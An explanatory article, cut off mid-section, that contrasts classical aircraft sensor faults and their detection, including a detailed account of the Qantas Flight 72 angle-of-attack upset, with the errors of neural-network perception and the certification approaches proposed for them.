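# How learned perception errors differ from classical sensor faults

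## Sensor faults and how aircraft detect them

An airliner's flight control computers use measurements of airspeed, altitude, attitude and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air). A sensor fault occurs when damage, wear, contamination or an electronic defect makes a sensor depart from its normal behaviour. Aircraft designers expect such faults, and over several decades they have settled on a short list of fault types and a set of checks against them. The failure of one sensor usually has no effect on the flight.

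A neural network that interprets camera images fails differently from a faulty sensor. It can produce a false output while all the hardware works. It repeats the mistake whenever it gets the same input, the false output often looks normal, and every copy of the network makes the same mistake. Engineers disagree about how to treat such a component. Some class its mistakes as design errors, some model it as another imperfect sensor, and some don't trust it and use safeguards outside the network to limit its effect on the aircraft. All three approaches borrow from how aircraft already handle ordinary sensors.

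### The standard fault types

The usual notation adds the fault to the truth. Wan and Keviczky (2016), in *Implementation of real-time moving horizon estimation*, write the reading of an angle-of-attack sensor as a sum of three terms. In slightly simpler letters:

y(t) = x(t) + f(t) + n(t)

Here y is the reading at time t, x is the true angle, n is the small random noise of a healthy sensor, and f is the fault. A healthy sensor has f = 0. Most fault types give f a particular shape, starting at some time t₀.

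| Fault | What happens to the signal after t₀ | Typical physical cause |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck | y(t) = y(t₀), so f(t) = y(t₀) − x(t) − n(t) | Ice or a worn bearing jams a moving part, or the electronics stop refreshing the value |
| Bias | f(t) = b, a constant | A bent or misaligned probe, a calibration error |
| Drift | f(t) = r·(t − t₀), with r small | Ageing electronics, slow build-up of dirt |
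| Spike | f(t) = A for a short time d, then 0 | A loose connector, electrical interference, a corrupted data word |
| Excess noise | The variance of n(t) rises well above its usual value | Poor grounding, electromagnetic interference |
| Runaway | f(t) = R·(t − t₀), with R large, until y reaches the end of its scale and stays there | A broken wire or a short circuit |
| Oscillation | f(t) = a·cos(ω₀t + φ) | A failing electronic component that adds a periodic signal |

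*Sensor Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Jombo, Zhang and Lu, 2024) attributes sensor faults in general to ageing, wear, physical damage and electrical interference, and ties only a couple of types to more specific causes. Its nine categories include saturation, where the quantity goes beyond what the sensor can measure. Saturation can happen when nothing has broken, because someone chose a sensor with the wrong range. The oscillation formula comes from *Fault Detection and Isolation of Aircraft Air Data/Inertial System* (Berdjag, Cieslak and Zolghadri, 2013). Airframe makers care about oscillation because a small periodic error in one reading can pass through the control loop and shake several control surfaces at once.

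Bias has a wider meaning than the constant b in the table. It covers any error whose average is not zero, either overall or within some set of conditions, so a probe that reads correctly in level flight but half a degree high in every left turn is also biased. A stuck sensor has zero error, apart from noise, at t₀, the moment it sticks. The error grows only as the true angle moves away from the frozen value.

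Each formula has very few parameters. A drift has a start time and a slope, and a spike has a start time, a height and a duration. Engineers can therefore inject thousands of drifts and spikes into a simulator, vary these parameters over their full plausible range, and see how the aircraft responds. Much of people's confidence in sensor monitoring comes from these tests.

### The checks

The sensor unit first tests itself and labels its output valid or invalid. The flight control computer ignores any output labeled invalid. The later checks exist because self-tests miss some faults.

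**Range and rate checks** compare each reading with fixed limits, y_min ≤ y ≤ y_max, and its change since the last sample with the fastest change the aircraft could physically make. If a computer samples 25 times a second and the angle of attack cannot plausibly change faster than 20 degrees a second, two successive readings should differ by no more than 0.8 degrees. A rate limiter accepts the reading but limits the size of each step. These limits stop large spikes and fast runaways, but they miss modest biases, slow drifts and stuck readings, which pass the rate check because their rate of change is zero.

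**Frozen signal.** A healthy sensor's reading always fluctuates because of its noise, n(t). The test flags a sensor if the difference between its largest and smallest readings in a recent window is smaller than that noise would produce. It has to rely on noise because the aircraft's motion may barely change the reading for long periods. Goupil, Dayre and Brot, Airbus flight control engineers, warn in *From theory to flight tests* that a long-range aircraft may cruise for hours without any noticeable variation in its flight parameters. If the electronics round the reading so coarsely that the noise disappears, the test cannot distinguish a healthy sensor in smooth air from a frozen one.

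Airliners usually carry three sensors for each important quantity, and the computer uses the median of their readings. If two sensors are healthy, the median always lies within the range of their readings, whatever the third reports. One faulty sensor can therefore shift the selected value slightly, but never outside that range. Some systems use a weighted average instead. In the scheme that Berdjag and colleagues describe as current industrial practice, the median gets a weight of 0.5 and each of the other two readings gets 0.25. This uses all three sensors, but a faulty one can distort the result until the computer removes it.

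**Residuals against a threshold.** A residual is the difference between a measurement and a value predicted from other sensors or from a model of the vehicle: r = y − ŷ. Wan and Keviczky predict the angle of attack from ground speed, pitch angle, pitch rate, load factors and altitude, together with an estimate of the wind. They then score each sensor by the root mean square of its last N residuals,

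J = √( (r₁² + r₂² + … + r_N²) / N )

and declare the sensor faulty when J exceeds a threshold a set number of times within the window. The appeal of a model is that it offers an opinion from outside the group of three, and Wan and Keviczky built theirs for cases in which two of the three sensors fail together.

Jombo and colleagues point out that even a healthy sensor has a nonzero residual, because of noise, disturbances such as gusts, and errors in the model. The threshold has to sit above these effects and below the smallest fault that matters, and that range may be narrow. Berdjag and colleagues add that engineers must set thresholds in advance for every possible flight scenario, through long and costly experiments. According to Goupil and colleagues, false alarms must be rarer than breakdowns of the flight control computer itself, and undetected faults must occur less than once per billion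 flight hours. For example, if a fault occurs once per 100,000 flight hours, the check must miss fewer than one in 10,000 occurrences.

**Confirmation time.** A disagreement between units must persist, typically for about a second, before the computer rejects one. Gusts and stray bits often cause brief disagreements, so a computer that rejected a unit at the first one would soon have none left. Losing a unit is also serious, and on some aircraft the rejection lasts for the rest of the flight.

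An oscillating reading swings out of the permitted band and back, so a timer that restarts at every return may never run out. Berdjag and colleagues replace the timer with a counter that goes up by two for each sample in which a unit agrees with no other unit and down by one for each sample in which it fully agrees with another. A unit that agrees with no other in more than a third of samples, and fully agrees with another in the rest, will eventually reach the counter's limit. In their simulations, this soft version of voting detected a half-degree oscillation within 0.13 to 0.63 seconds, depending on its frequency.

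During the second it takes to confirm a fault, the computer has flagged a reading as suspect but has not yet rejected it. It must still send a value to the control laws, the formulas that turn measurements and pilot inputs into movements of the control surfaces.

### One stuck sensor, step by step

A hypothetical aircraft has three angle-of-attack units, A, B and C, a threshold of 1.0 degree from the median, and a confirmation time of one second, or 25 samples. Unit C sticks when the true angle is 4.5 degrees. At that moment A reads 4.6, B reads 4.4 and C reads 4.5, so the stuck unit has the most accurate reading.

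The aircraft then speeds up and its angle of attack falls to 3.0 degrees. Now A reads 3.1, B reads 2.9 and C still reads 4.5. All three values are within range, and none has changed too fast. The frozen-signal test would catch C in time, but suppose its window is long and has not yet filled. That leaves voting:

1. The computer sorts the readings into 2.9, 3.1 and 4.5, and selects 3.1.
2. It measures each unit's distance from 3.1. Unit A is at 0, B at 0.2 and C at 1.4.
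3. Only C exceeds the threshold of 1.0, so a timer starts for C. Meanwhile the control laws receive 3.1, which is wrong by a tenth of a degree.
4. After 25 samples with C still outside, the computer rejects it.
5. With two units left, the computer uses their average, (3.1 + 2.9)/2 = 3.0.

Under the weighted scheme, the control laws would have received 0.5 × 3.1 + 0.25 × 2.9 + 0.25 × 4.5 = 3.4 degrees during that second, and the value would then have jumped to 3.0 on rejection. Berdjag and colleagues object to this jump because a sudden step in a measurement can disturb the controller that uses it.

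If the true angle had fallen only to 3.7, with A and B close to it, C would have stayed within the threshold and the computer would have kept it indefinitely. That is tolerable because the median would still come from A or B. A further failure is harder to handle. Suppose C is no longer in use and A drifts until it reads 4.3 while B reads 2.9. The computer can detect the disagreement but can't tell which sensor is right. In the standard scheme, it discards both and uses the last good value.

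Voting assumes that the healthy units outnumber the faulty ones. If two of three probes froze together at 4.5 degrees, the median would be 4.5 and the computer would reject the one unit that still worked. Goupil and colleagues show the same problem in airspeed data from real flight, where two of three readings run away together and ordinary voting would have produced a wrong speed. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on ADDSAFE, a European project on aircraft fault detection, states that voting relies on a fault-free majority. It adds that manufacturers have shown two simultaneous wrong measurements to be "extremely improbable", a certification term that means less than once in a billion flight hours.

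### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, one faulty air data inertial reference unit out of three was enough to cause an in-flight upset on a Qantas Airbus A330. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated for three years and published its final report, *In-flight upset*, in 2011.

Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was flying from Singapore to Perth. It carried three air data inertial reference units, which process signals from the aircraft's probes and gyroscopes and send out data including airspeed, altitude and angle of attack. At 12:40:26 local time, in smooth cruise at 37,000 feet, unit 1 began sending data with spikes in it. Two seconds later the autopilot disconnected. Stall and overspeed warnings sounded on and off. The airspeed and altitude on the captain's display fluctuated while those on the first officer's stayed steady, so the captain used the first officer's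 display and the standby instruments to fly.

At 12:42:27 the aircraft pitched abruptly nose-down. The captain pulled back on his sidestick at once, but the controls did not respond for about two seconds. By then the nose had dropped to as much as 8.4 degrees below the horizon, and the aircraft lost 690 feet before it began to climb back. The force threw almost everyone without a seat belt against the ceiling. A milder pitch-down followed at 12:45:08. The crew diverted to Learmonth, Western Australia, and landed at 13:32. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously.

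The flight control computers had ordered the dive. There was no turbulence, and the elevators, the tail surfaces that control pitch, were working properly. To prevent a stall, the computers' software pushes the nose down when the angle of attack gets too high, and for a moment it used a value of 26 degrees when the true angle was about 2.3 degrees.

How did a single bad unit get that far? For most quantities the A330 used the middle of three values. Angle of attack was an exception, for reasons of geometry. Sensor 1 sits on the left of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 sit close together on the right. When the aircraft slips sideways through the air, 2 and 3 can be wrong in the same way and outvote sensor 1 when it is right. This had actually happened. In December 1991, on a test flight of the closely related A340, the original algorithm rejected unit 1 while its angle of attack was the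 correct one. Airbus redesigned the algorithm, and the new version worked like this:

1. Every 40 milliseconds, compare the three readings with their median. If one of them stays beyond a threshold for more than one second, reject the air data from that unit for the remainder of the flight.
2. In normal operation, give the control laws the average of readings 1 and 2, with a limit on how fast that average may change.
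3. If reading 1 or reading 2 strays beyond the threshold, stop using the current readings and hold the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
4. When the 1.2 seconds are over, take the average of the current readings 1 and 2 for one sample, with no rate limit and no comparison with the median. Then go back to normal operation.

The holding period protects the computer from bad readings while it confirms a fault. If reading 1 jumps to a wrong value and stays there, or runs away, the hold begins as soon as the reading crosses the threshold. The computer rejects the faulty unit after one second, so when the hold expires at 1.2 seconds, it averages only the other two readings. A single short spike also starts a hold, but the spike is over before the hold ends. Step 4 takes an unguarded sample because Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest that an aircraft in a dynamic manoeuvre could safely fly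 on a remembered value, so the algorithm had to take a fresh reading before it could start another hold.

The computer can accept a false reading if unit 1 produces two spikes and the second is present 1.2 seconds after the first begins. The first spike starts the hold but lasts less than a second, so the rejection timer never runs out. The hold expires during the second spike, and the computer accepts the next readings, 50.6 degrees from unit 1 and 2.3 degrees from unit 2, without checking them. Their average is a little over 26 degrees.

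The remaining safeguards then made matters worse. The rate limit, which resumed after that one sample, slowed the return to the true value once the spike had ended. In response to the false angle, the stall protection added 4 degrees of nose-down elevator and a compensation for high-speed flight added another 6. Both functions stayed active for about 1.8 seconds, during which the captain's sidestick had no effect on pitch. Airbus reproduced the recorded movement in simulation with a false reading that persisted for about 400 milliseconds after the hold. The later, milder dive required a more complex pattern of at least four spikes and two holding periods.

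The spikes probably arose inside unit 1, where the ATSB concluded that the processor combined the value of one quantity with the label of another. The unit then sent out the spikes marked as valid. Investigators never found the trigger. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2009), an interim report, describes tests with vibration, rapid temperature changes and electromagnetic interference that found nothing relevant. It also explains how a single high-energy particle from the upper atmosphere can flip a bit in a chip. The final report leaves that possibility open for lack of evidence. The same kind of failure is known to have occurred on only two other flights in over 128 million hours of unit operation. One of them, in 2006, involved the same unit on the same aircraft. It produced false stall warnings for half an hour but did not affect the flight path, because the spikes never occurred 1.2 seconds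 apart in the pattern that would have changed it.

The designers' safety assessment listed the outcome that occurred, a pitch-down command that the crew could not counteract, and rated it "hazardous". The designers identified one way this could happen, which was two units giving wrong angles at the same time, and put the probability below one in a billion per flight hour. Airbus had considered runaways and spikes from a single unit, and had concluded that the algorithm could withstand any failure of one unit. It knew that spikes occurred on many flights, but in its experience there were very few on any one flight. The supplier's analysis of how the unit could fail did not mention repeated spikes. The real fault was also less regular than the textbook spike fault, which Jombo and colleagues define by spikes at regular intervals. Unit 1 produced spikes at different times and rates for each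 quantity.

So the tests used the shapes on the list, and the algorithm passed because it could handle them. The ATSB remarks that nobody would realistically have simulated two spikes 1.2 seconds apart without already suspecting a problem there. This kind of validation covers the fault patterns that the designers imagined. The service record could not have exposed the gap much sooner either. One such event in 28 million flight hours is a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. That is within the range the certification guidance allowed for a hazardous failure, but above Airbus's own stricter target of one in a billion.

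The ATSB thought that systematically examining all types of input in each mode of the algorithm, and especially at the transitions between modes, would probably have found the flaw. That is realistic for a small algorithm with three inputs, though the ATSB accepts that it would not be simple for a whole flight control system. The fix was also small. According to the ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm*, the new version removed the 1.2-second hold and added a check on whether each reading is oscillating, rejecting it for the rest of the flight if so. A related notice, ATSB (2011), records that Airbus also added the lesson about incorrect input patterns to its guidance for system designers.

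### The camera and the network

A learned perception component takes input from an ordinary sensor, usually a camera, which produces a grid of numbers many times a second. Software crops and rescales the grid and passes it to a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with millions of adjustable coefficients. The network outputs, for example, the position of a runway's corners in the image or a box around another aircraft, and further code may convert that into a distance or an angle for the flight controls. Before the system enters service, training adjusts the coefficients until the outputs match the correct answers on a large set of example images. The coefficients normally stay fixed after that, and they are the same on every aircraft with the same software version. The camera can have any of the faults in the table above: it can freeze on one frame, a failing chip can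 add noise, and a cracked or dirty lens can distort part of every picture. These are sensor faults even when the first visible symptom is a wrong output from the network, and cleaning or replacing the camera fixes them. A learned perception error is a wrong output from a component whose hardware and camera are working as designed. For example, the camera delivers a sharp picture of a taxiway, and the network marks the corners of a runway on it. A new camera would not fix this error, and a second copy of the network would mark the same corners on the same picture. Errors caused by low sun or fog are also learned perception errors, provided that the camera is rendering the scene as its makers intended. The wrong output may be within range and move smoothly from frame to frame, in which case it passes the checks that engineers built for sensors.

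## The view that network mistakes are design errors

If a network marks the corners of a runway on a taxiway while the camera and processor are both working, a mechanic has nothing to replace. Some safety engineers conclude that "fault" is the wrong word. In their view, the mistake was in the network before its first flight, because it follows from the structure, training images and labels that the developers chose. The A330's angle-of-attack algorithm had an error of this kind. It accepted the second spike, as Airbus had programmed it to do, and Airbus fixed the error by changing the algorithm.

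The argument rests on determinism. A network in service has fixed coefficients, so it is a mathematical function that always gives the same output for the same pixel values. Engineers often estimate an instrument's uncertainty by repeating a measurement and looking at the scatter. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint study by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Swiss company Daedalean, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) note that this method makes no sense for a network and a single image, because repeated runs give the same answer even when it is wrong.

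In flight, though, no two images are identical, if only because of camera noise, so the claim has to be that a systematic failure recurs whenever its triggering conditions recur, because its cause lies in the design. Cima and colleagues distinguish isolated wrong outputs, where changing one pixel may be enough to get the right answer, from whole regions of similar images that go wrong because the training data contained few of them or because the task is harder there. The design-error view fits the second situation best. If low sun on wet concrete causes errors in the corners today, it will do so again next week. An isolated error is just as much a property of the function, but it looks like noise to anyone watching the output.

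Safety standards for cars already treat faults and learned errors separately. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, explains that functional safety standards deal with malfunctions, meaning random hardware faults and systematic errors in hardware or software. Their methods suit the computer that runs the network but do little about the limits of the trained model. For those, Burton uses ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard about hazards that arise when everything works as built. In his causal chain, a limitation in the training data or the network's structure leaves an insufficiency in the model, some condition in the input triggers it, and the model gives a wrong output. If later processing does not catch the error, the system acts on it. The insufficiency has existed since training and only its trigger occurs at a particular time, whereas a vane becomes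 faulty at the moment t₀ when it sticks.

### How training produces the errors

Training looks for the coefficients w that make the average error on N labelled images as small as possible. For a network that outputs positions, a common version is

L(w) = (1/N) · Σ ‖f(xᵢ; w) − yᵢ‖²

where xᵢ is an image, yᵢ is its label and f(xᵢ; w) is the network's output. Nothing in the formula defines a runway. The only guidance comes from the images, their labels and the rule that the average should be low.

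The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) traces perception errors to gaps in the training data, the low weight of rare cases, misleading cues and labeling mistakes. Rare cases have little weight because training minimizes the average error. Suppose one image in 100 shows a runway at night. Cutting the squared error on night images by 20 lowers the average by only 0.2, while cutting it by 0.3 on all the other images lowers the average by about 0.3. If training cannot do both, it will reduce the error on the other images and leave the error on night images high.

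*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of a gap in training data. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published the report, but it is not FAA policy. The networks estimate from flight-simulator images how far a small aircraft is from the runway centreline, and at what angle. One network trained only on morning images had a mean squared error of 2.3 on new morning images and 103 on night images, about 45 times as much. A network trained on morning, afternoon, overcast and night images had an error of 15.7 on night images.

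That is a large improvement, but the same network scored between 2.7 and 3.7 in the other conditions. A scarcity of night images can't explain the rest of the gap, because they made up a quarter of the combined training set. A network trained on night images alone did worse, at 21.6. The developers had shrunk every image to 8 × 16 grey values, and night images that small may not contain enough information to locate the centreline, however many the network is trained on.

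Errors in the training labels can also cause a network to make mistakes. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had people re-label four widely used image collections, with at least 11 annotators judging the class of each object. In KITTI, a collection of street scenes, the number of labelled objects rose from 39,597 to 63,348. Every unlabelled car counts as background, so training penalises a network for finding it. The 60 percent rise overstates the harm, since many of the added objects are tiny or lie in areas that the original annotators had deliberately left out. Among objects at least 40 pixels high on which the new annotators largely agreed, missing boxes came to 2.4 percent of the original labels, badly placed boxes to 5.5 percent and wrong classes to 1.2 percent.

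Badly placed labels matter most for landing, where the task is to determine position. In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) describe an open dataset of about 110,000 synthetic images of runways on approach. They began with a public database of runway corners and found that its positions were usually a few metres off, enough to make a label unusable. To correct them, they pointed a virtual camera straight down at each runway end and trained a detector on 500 hand-labelled images to find the threshold markings. They then converted the markings' pixel positions into coordinates. Any consistent offset in the detector's output would therefore pass into the labels used to train the next network. Automatic label checks offer limited protection against this. *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets* (2026) reports that one family of checks reliably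 found wrong classes but had difficulty detecting misplaced boxes.

The hardest errors to foresee come from features that merely accompany the target. Cima and colleagues repeat a folk tale about a tank detector that had learned to tell the time of day, because the photographs with and without tanks were taken at different hours. They say the images should evenly cover every combination of time of day and presence of a tank. Training then gains nothing by using time of day, because it carries no information about tanks. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) tests the problem with synthetic images of four vehicle types in four settings, such as a city or off-road, where vehicle type correlates with setting in the training images. Most of the standard remedies failed almost completely. The one that did well used outlines showing which pixels belonged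 to the vehicle.

Cima and colleagues show an example from Daedalean's own work, a screenshot in which a network trained to detect aircraft has put a box around a traffic cone and labelled it a helicopter. The training images included the Robinson R66, a light helicopter whose rotor sits on a tall part that tapers like a cone. The cone shape had probably become strong evidence for a helicopter, but this explanation rests on the resemblance alone. The study reports no test of it, such as retraining without the R66.

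Still, the case shows why some engineers speak of design errors. The camera recorded the cone properly and the processor computed correctly. If the same cone were in the same place tomorrow, the box would probably reappear. The obvious repair is to add pictures of cones, labelled as background, to the training data. The even-coverage rule would have helped only if someone had thought to list cones as a condition to cover, as with the double spike on the A330.

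### Missed, invented, mislabelled and misplaced objects

An angle-of-attack sensor outputs a single number, while a detector outputs a list of objects, which may be empty. Anyone calculating the detector's error must first decide which listed object corresponds to which real one.

Evaluators usually score a reported box by its overlap with the true box. They divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, and often require a score above 0.5. For example, suppose a distant runway's true box is 100 pixels wide and 20 high, and the reported box is the same size but 10 pixels too low. The boxes share 1,000 square pixels and together cover 3,000, so the score is 0.33. The evaluation counts this as one missed runway and one false detection, although a person would say the network found the runway but placed it slightly too low.

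It helps to divide detection errors into finer categories. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) divides false detections into boxes of the wrong size around a real pedestrian, boxes close to a pedestrian but in the wrong place, and "ghost" detections with no pedestrian nearby. It argues that a false box beside a crowd disrupts an automated car less than a ghost detection on an empty road.

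Missed objects, ghosts (reports of objects that aren't there) and wrong classes have no close match among the standard sensor faults. When a network misses an aircraft, its output is the same as the correct output for an empty sky. A ghost adds an object to the output, whereas a pressure sensor can't report a second airspeed. The nearest standard fault to a ghost is a spike, but a spike is gone in a moment, while a ghost can last as long as the object mistaken for an aircraft, such as a traffic cone, stays in view. A threshold on jump size can't catch a wrong class, because there is no numerical distance between "helicopter" and "traffic cone".

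A misplaced object is the perception error most like a sensor bias, but a small shift in the image can become a large error in the world. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) note that a runway several kilometres away may be less than ten pixels wide, and that an error of more than two pixels can shift the aircraft's calculated position by hundreds of metres. At an airport with parallel runways, a network can also mark all four corners of the wrong runway perfectly. To avoid this, Valentin and colleagues add a small coloured block in a corner of each image to show which runway they mean.

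The severity of each form depends on the use. For a fully autonomous aircraft, Cima and colleagues rate an unreported failure to detect traffic on a collision course as catastrophic. They give misleading detections the same rating because the aircraft could pitch down close to the ground to avoid traffic that isn't there.

### Rigour without a line of code to check

Aviation has long experience with design errors and does not manage them with failure rates. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) outlines the certification process. Engineers list the ways each function could fail and rate each failure by its effect, from catastrophic to none. The rating sets a maximum probability of that failure per flight hour. For hardware, engineers can work towards that limit by counting failures, because parts wear out and break at rates that can be measured from tests and service records.

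Software does not wear out. A program with an error fails every time a flight reaches the conditions that expose the error, and only then. Running a thousand copies on a bench under the same conditions would not show how often it fails in service. So software gets a development assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it would have no effect on safety. The level determines how much evidence the developers must give that they specified, wrote and tested the program properly. The standard for software is DO-178C. Complex electronic hardware has a similar standard, DO-254, because chips can also contain design errors.

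A simple example shows what this rigour involves. Suppose a requirement tells the computer to push the nose down if the angle of attack is above a limit and the aircraft is airborne. The developers can point to the lines of code that carry it out, and from each line back to the requirement. As Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, explains, testers of the most critical software must also make every decision in the code, and every condition within it, take each possible value. In full, the rule asks them to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Three tests are enough here:

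1. High angle, airborne: the nose goes down.
2. Low angle, airborne: nothing happens.
3. High angle, on the ground: nothing happens.

A neural network's code multiplies, adds and applies the same simple function millions of times, with hardly any decisions. A few images will execute every line, so passing this kind of check would mean very little. Researchers have proposed using test images that activate every neuron, the small calculating units of the network, but Goodloe considers this easy to achieve and not very meaningful. No line of the code is specific to runways. The distinction between a runway and a taxiway is spread over the coefficients, and nobody can say which of them carry out the requirement.

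Engineers can't write down what a runway looks like in terms of pixels, and if they could, they would hardly need to train a network. Goodloe uses the term "actionable specification" for a requirement precise enough to test against, and asks what one would be for a hummingbird. Collision avoidance does have such a specification, because engineers know how to build it by conventional means. Goodloe recommends concentrating on tasks like this, and that advice leaves out camera perception for now.

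EASA has instead moved the rigour to an earlier stage. Under what it calls learning assurance, developers write requirements for the data, check that the data meet them, control the training process, test the result, and test again after moving the network to the aircraft's computer. For example, one requirement in the report by Paul and colleagues is that the training data include all known natural variations of the input that can affect the output. An inspector can check that up to a point, but the requirement doesn't cover variations that nobody has identified.

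### Looking inside a landing network

Developers usually judge whether training has worked by the network's score on held-out data, images they set aside and never used for training. Valentin and colleagues argue that this isn't enough for an aircraft. DO-178C already states that testing can't show the absence of errors, and the problem is worse for a network, which can score well by detecting something that usually appears with a runway rather than the runway itself. In LARD 2.0, for example, half the airports are in the training set and half are in the test set, so no runway appears in both. But all the images show good weather, so a network that relied on some feature of clear days would do equally well on both halves.

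Valentin and colleagues therefore looked at what happens between input and output. Their network cuts an image into 256 patches and turns each patch p into a list of 384 numbers, z_p. A small final stage then locates each corner of the runway by giving every patch a weight α_p, which depends on z_p, and averaging the positions c_p of the patches:

corner = Σ α_p · c_p

The final stage has only about 1,500 coefficients, so nearly all the processing needed to recognise a runway has to happen earlier and be reflected in the lists z_p.

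The individual numbers in these lists don't stand for anything recognisable. Valentin and colleagues searched for 512 patterns, which they call atoms, that could nearly reproduce the list for any patch by adding together at most eight of them in the right amounts. Some atoms responded to threshold markings or the edge of the tarmac, and others to the texture of one image source.

They then sorted the atoms without looking at their effect on accuracy. The images came from four sources, including a flight simulator and Bing Maps, which show the same kind of scene in different visual styles. An atom active about equally often in all four counted as content, and one active mainly in one or two counted as style. They split the atoms at the median, so half fell in each group. Finally, they estimated how much the last stage relies on each atom by multiplying the strength of its connection to the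 output by its average activity. Content atoms accounted for 82 percent of the total.

The figure is encouraging, but part of the excess over 50 percent may come from the method, because atoms active in all four sources tend to be active more often overall, and the score rises with activity. A second network, which started from random coefficients instead of a pretrained model, had a content share of 80 percent and a typical error of 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 pixels for the first. Valentin and colleagues accept that the share does not explain the difference in accuracy. They also warn that the method would count as content anything that all four sources share, such as the clear skies in LARD 2.0.

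The method probably would not have caught the traffic cone. The tapering part under the rotor belongs to the helicopter and looks much the same in every image source, so an atom that responds to it would probably count as content. Sorting by source can expose a network that relies on the texture of Bing Maps, but not one that relies on too small a part of the real object.

Valentin and colleagues also built a check for use in flight, which accepts an output only if enough of the expected atoms are active. They tested it with 34 atoms on images that contained a runway and on crops of the same images with all four runway corners cut off. Given one image of each kind, the check would rank the runway image higher 96 percent of the time. This test was easy because it did not include images in which the runway was in view but the network misplaced its corners.

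So far, interpretability gives an inspector pictures of what each atom responds to and an estimate of how much depends on that atom, neither of which a test score provides. Valentin and colleagues describe this as a first piece of evidence and say certification would need more, including a specification of which atoms should count as content.

### Overarching Properties

Another approach leaves the inside of the network alone and asks what a convincing safety argument would have to contain. The FAA and NASA are considering a framework called the Overarching Properties as an alternative to the existing standards for software that doesn't fit them. A product is acceptable if its makers can show that it has three properties:

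- **Intent:** the behaviour they specified is what the users need, correctly and completely.
- **Correctness:** the product behaves as specified under all foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the specification doesn't call for does no unacceptable harm.

Paul and colleagues at GE applied the framework to an imaginary system that steers an aircraft to the centre of the runway after touchdown. Three cameras feed three networks, and a flight management computer combines their outputs. The researchers assigned the system level A because a wrong command at landing speed could be catastrophic.

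Innocuity caused the most trouble. In ordinary software, developers can find and remove code that no requirement calls for, but nobody can identify the unneeded parts of a network. Paul and colleagues instead list everything the network might do that could contribute to harm, then write a requirement to deal with each item, either on the network or on the equipment that receives its output. If the list is complete, no part of the network can do unacceptable harm, whatever its purpose.

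The paper accepts that a network will sometimes be wrong on a normal image it has never seen and, unusually, treats this as acceptable behaviour for such a model, not necessarily a failure. It still puts these errors on the list because they can cause a failure of the aircraft. The network can't detect the error itself, so the flight management computer is required to announce a failure when all three networks disagree for ten cycles in a row. This check could miss an error if the networks share the same flaw, because they might then agree.

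The argument depends on how complete the list is. Paul and colleagues admit that completeness is hard to prove for a real-world system, and the A330's safety assessment shows how an incomplete list can mislead. The report also sets out what developers would have to prove, but does not prove it for any actual system. It is useful for identifying precisely where evidence is missing.

### Can anyone find all the errors?

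The main objection to the design-error view is that its remedy never ends. Engineers could correct the A330 algorithm because it had three inputs and a handful of modes. A colour image of 512 × 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers. Burton writes the ideal requirement as

for every input i: if A(i), then G(i, M(i))

where A stands for the assumptions about the operating conditions, M(i) is the system's output and G is what that output has to satisfy. He concedes that nobody can prove this for a realistic system. The National Academies go further and say that learned perception will never be perfect, so designers must plan for its errors. Repairs carry a risk of their own as well. Retraining adjusts the coefficients together, so a network that has learned to ignore cones may do worse on some picture that it used to get right.

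Defenders of the view reply that aviation has never required proof. DO-178C doesn't guarantee error-free software either, and people trust it because of the disciplined search for errors behind it. Burton proposes a similar search for networks. Developers measure the failures, trace them to their causes, change the data or the model, add checks that run during operation, and repeat until the evidence is convincing. If it never is, they have to narrow the conditions in which the system may operate or expect less of it. Cima and colleagues similarly advise correcting the training data where that removes the systematic error, and otherwise identifying the region of inputs where it occurs and protecting the aircraft there by other means.

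The reply works well for conditions that people can name, such as night. Paul and colleagues' figures show that night is a problem, and that training on night images removes most of it but leaves a good deal. A developer could forbid the system to operate at night and enforce the rule with a clock. The reply works less well for the traffic cone, because nobody would have written an operating manual that listed objects shaped like the part under an R66's rotor. After the developers have dealt with cones, they still don't know what the next such object will be.

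Burton accepts that some errors will remain. He concludes that the system is acceptable if its outputs meet their requirements on a large enough share of inputs, with each input weighted by how often it occurs. This criterion makes a network's safety a matter of probability again, as it is for a sensor.

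## The view that a network is another imperfect sensor

Aircraft already fly with sensors that are always slightly wrong. Every angle-of-attack reading contains noise, but engineers know roughly how large the noise is, and the flight control computer combines the reading with others to compensate. Some engineers want to treat a trained network the same way. They still correct the errors they find, but they don't expect to find them all. They measure how often the network is wrong and by how much, and design the rest of the system to tolerate that much error.

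Cima and colleagues set out this analogy for aviation in work that EASA and Daedalean finished in 2021. They start from a true function, here called g, that gives the right answer for every image, such as the position of each aircraft in view. Nobody can write g down. Training produces a network f that approximates g, much as a vane approximates the true angle of attack. The error on an image x is

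e(x) = f(x) − g(x)

and it takes the place of the fault and noise terms in the sensor formula. Cima and colleagues consider the analogy appropriate because guarantees about a network are probabilistic, as they are for any sensor. The measurements are right on average, but any single one may be off.

The analogy also shapes the design. Cima and colleagues give the network only single images and leave everything that depends on time to conventional tracking software. The network thus takes the place of a sensor, and its output goes into the kind of software that engineers already use to combine sensor readings. But while a technician can check a vane by setting it to a known angle, a network is usually checked against boxes that people have drawn on images, and two people rarely draw exactly the same box.

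### The bound on average error

The guarantee takes the form of an upper limit on the average error in use. With the letters above, it is

E[ m(f(x), g(x)) ] < E_D + ε

- **x** is an image drawn at random from the operating domain, where each kind of image turns up as often as it does in real use.
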